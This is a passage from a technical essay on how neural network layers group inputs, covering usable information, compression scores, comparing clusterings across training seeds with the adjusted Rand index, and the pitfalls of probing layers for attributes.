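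These overlaps can shape a hidden layer. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) analyzes a simplified model and finds that the loss is lowest when contexts with the same set of possible next words collapse together in certain directions of the layer; sharing just one next word isn't enough. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) adds that the main patterns in the table of contexts and next words correspond to concepts, so a network can learn about meaning from the training data without any labels for it.

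But most long contexts occur only once in the training text, so each is followed by only one word. This makes the next word a function of the context in the training data, just as the digit is a function of the image in MNIST. The targets no longer overlap, so an ideal solution need not group contexts by meaning.

*Structure Before Collapse* studies this case in three artificial settings, where inputs share hidden attributes but each has its own label. The networks still grouped inputs by their attributes early in training. With enough capacity and time, the groups dissolved and all the inputs became equally far apart. Whether a network has such groups therefore depends on when its training stops. Training for a large language model may stop long before they dissolve, but these experiments don't establish that.

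Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared how more than 40 language models group items with how people do. They used 1,049 items from classic psychology experiments, in 34 categories such as birds and furniture. For each model, they ran k-means on the model's representations of the items, with as many clusters as there were human categories.

Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged about 0.45 for the models' input layers and 0.55 for the best layer of each model. Choosing the best layer afterwards somewhat inflates the second figure. BERT-large, an old model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times its size. Simple word vectors from before modern language models did about as well. Much of this structure evidently comes from which words occur together in text, and doesn't require a large network.

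The models did worse at showing which members of a category are typical. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues checked whether the vector for "robin" was closer to the vector for "bird" than the vector for "penguin" was. The correlation between closeness and human typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text.

Their best-known finding is that language models compress more efficiently than people do, at the expense of meaning. They scored each grouping C of the items X with

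I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to its cluster's center)

where a lower score is better. For a hard clustering, the first term equals H(C), the quantity that the DIB penalizes. There is no target to predict, so the second term rewards clusters whose members are close together in the model. This does distinguish groupings with equal cluster sizes, since exchanging a robin for a chair would increase the distances.

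All of the models' clusters scored better than the human categories. Much of this gap follows from the method, because k-means is designed to minimize the second term, and nobody chose the human categories to be compact in a language model's vectors. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the networks compress more than people do. Shani and colleagues also found no correlation between this score and the models' results on a broad exam-style test.

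The typicality result doesn't have this problem, but it depends on another choice, which was to look for typicality only in the angle between two vectors. A classifier trained to predict typicality from the same vectors might have found more.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the reader part of the definition. Choose a family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The usable information that a layer T gives about an attribute A is

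I_V(T→A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A|T)

Here H_V(A|T) is the lowest average of log₂(1/p) that any predictor in the family can achieve when given T, where p is the probability it assigns to the correct value of A. H_V(A) is the same quantity for predictors that aren't given T. If the family contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(A) − H_V(A|T) is the ordinary mutual information between A and T.

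The main example is an encrypted message. It holds as much information as the original text, but a reader who can't decrypt it learns practically nothing. Decrypting it creates usable information, so usable information doesn't obey the data processing inequality. This property suits neural networks, because the later layers of an image classifier can't have more information about the class than the pixels do, but they make far more of it usable.

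The measure depends on where the clusters are. Suppose a layer has a single unit and places collies, retrievers, teapots and coffeepots, all equally common, at four evenly spaced points. Every order is a perfect class copy, but a linear classifier finds some orders easier to read than others:

| Order along the line | All information about dog or pot | Linearly usable information about dog or pot | Linearly usable information about the class |
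|---|---|---|---|
| Collies, retrievers, teapots, coffeepots | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Collies, teapots, retrievers, coffeepots | 1 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Collies, teapots, coffeepots, retrievers | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A single threshold separates dogs from pots in the first row. In the last row, the dogs are at the two ends. A linear classifier's probability of "dog" can only rise or only fall along the line, so any gain on one breed brings a larger loss on the other classes. Its best choice is to give every picture a probability of 50%, which provides no usable information. (A threshold after the first point would still sort three of the four classes correctly, but this measure scores probabilities, not the share of correct answers.) The final column is the same in every row because a linear classifier with one score per class can pick out each of the four points, whatever their order. The measure therefore detects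 the sensible order only if a researcher tests for dogs and pots, not if they test only for the labels that the network learned.

Amjad and Geiger wanted a good representation to be robust as well as easy to read, but usable information doesn't guarantee robustness. If a classifier's weights can be arbitrarily large, two clusters 0.01 apart are as readable as two clusters 1 apart. With a maximum weight of 10, a linear classifier gets 0.99 bits about which cluster an input is in when the clusters are 1 apart, but only 0.04 bits when they are 0.01 apart. Xu and colleagues use such a limit when they prove how accurately one can estimate usable information from samples.

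Dubois and colleagues proposed the decodable information bottleneck, which penalizes within-class detail that a chosen family of classifiers can extract. To test whether such detail matters in ordinary networks, they trained 562 image classifiers with different settings, all of which fitted their training data almost perfectly, and measured how well the later layers could have learned arbitrary labels for images of the same class. Networks with more of this detail tended to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.47. The best of four other measures reached 0.39, although it had reached 0.48 in an earlier study with a slightly different setup.

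In another test, handwritten digits were printed over CIFAR10 pictures, and networks were trained to recognize only the pictures. Strengthening the penalty made it harder for a classifier from the chosen family to read the digit from the hidden layer. A more powerful classifier might still have read it, because the penalty only has to hide the digit from the chosen family. An interpreter who uses linear classifiers on a network trained against linear classifiers would therefore find very little, whatever the layer contained.

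Networks can also use information that is hard to see in their layers. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that simple linear features dominate a layer, so a network trained on an easy and a hard task together can look very much like one trained on the easy task alone. Finding the simple features is useful because they affect what the network does, but a picture of the layer may leave out something just as important to its behavior.

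### Comparing groupings across training runs

Suppose a network trained to compress groups collies with retrievers and teapots with coffeepots. A researcher can test whether these groupings mean anything by retraining the network several times, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. If the groupings differ between runs, as they did in Kolchinsky and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, the data and the objective don't determine them.

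The usual way to compare two groupings is the adjusted Rand index. It counts the pairs of items that both groupings put together and corrects for chance:

(shared pairs − expected shared pairs) / (largest possible number − expected shared pairs)

The expected number is the average for random groupings with the same cluster sizes, and the largest possible number is the average of the two groupings' totals. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones average 0. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) notes that the numbering of the clusters does not affect the index. The groupings can also have different numbers of clusters. In *One note in three* (2026), which grouped errors in notes written by medical AI systems, three seeds gave 17, 20 and 21 clusters, with an average index of 0.73.

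The network itself needs retraining. In both of those papers the seeds affected only the analysis of fixed data, so even perfect agreement would show only that the analysis was stable. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) compared repeating the clustering with retraining the model, using models of neurons in the mouse visual cortex. With many clusters, the results were already unstable when the clustering was repeated on one model, and they agreed even less across separately trained models.

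The researcher also has to decide what counts as an item. If the items are images, the correction for chance assumes that any image could go in any cluster. But these networks keep whole classes together, which makes even unrelated groupings look similar. For equally common classes with many images each, the average index between two random groupings is:

| Groupings | Items are images | Items are classes |
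|---|---|---|
| Four classes in two pairs | 0.33 | 0 |
| Ten classes in five pairs | 0.44 | 0 |
| Ten classes in clusters of 8, 1 and 1 | 0.06 | 0 |

With ten classes grouped into pairs, a researcher who treated images as the items and found an index of 0.44 might think that the runs partly agreed, when they agreed no more than they would by chance. Treating classes as the items instead avoids this mistake. The researcher could also shuffle the class names within each grouping many times, which preserves the cluster sizes, and compare the real index with those from the shuffled groupings.

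Whether the groupings are sensible is a separate question from whether the runs agree. With four classes in two pairs, chance alone gives the sensible pairing one time in three, so a single run is almost no evidence. If ten runs all form two pairs, chance gives at least six sensible pairings 8% of the time and at least seven 2% of the time. The researcher should decide which pairing is sensible before seeing the results, for example from people's ratings of how similar the classes are.

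Even perfect agreement can reflect something uninteresting, such as class frequency, which may be why the digits 1 and 7 stood alone in one of Kolchinsky and colleagues' networks. To check, the researcher can train on equally many images of each class, or change which classes are common and see whether the grouping changes too. The network's design can also produce the same grouping every time, so repeating the test with a different design is worthwhile. Yang and colleagues would have reached the opposite conclusion about subclasses if they had tried only VGG.

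An ordinary classifier that fits its labels keeps whole classes separate, so there is no grouping of classes to compare. The researcher can group the class centers by distance or look for subclusters within each class. Merging known classes before training, as Yang and colleagues did, is a good way to check that the method can find subclusters when they exist.

### Probing for what the label leaves out

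The remaining step is to test whether the layer holds information about attributes that the label doesn't determine, such as whether a picture shows an indoor or outdoor scene. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on the frozen layer's outputs to predict the attribute and then tested on new images.

The attribute has to be independent of the label, or the researcher has to correct for the connection. Suppose half the pictures show dogs and half show pots, and that 80% of the dogs are outdoors and 80% of the pots indoors. From a layer that records only "dog" or "pot", a probe can predict the scene correctly 80% of the time, which is 0.28 bits of information, even though the layer holds nothing about the scene beyond the label. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a measure that corrects for this by counting only the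 usable information a layer adds when another variable is already known. In this example, the layer adds zero bits when that variable is the label.

It also helps to run the same probe on an untrained network of the same design. Random weights can preserve a lot of detail about an image, so a probe can succeed even if training contributed nothing. If the probe fails, the layer may still encode the attribute in a form the probe can't read. A more flexible probe, or one applied to an earlier layer, may find it.

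A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the attribute either. To test whether it does, the researcher can shift the layer's activity in the direction the probe reads and see whether the network's prediction changes. In a layer like BioCLIP 2's, shifting the activity along the variation within a species should not change the predicted species, even if a probe can read that variation well.
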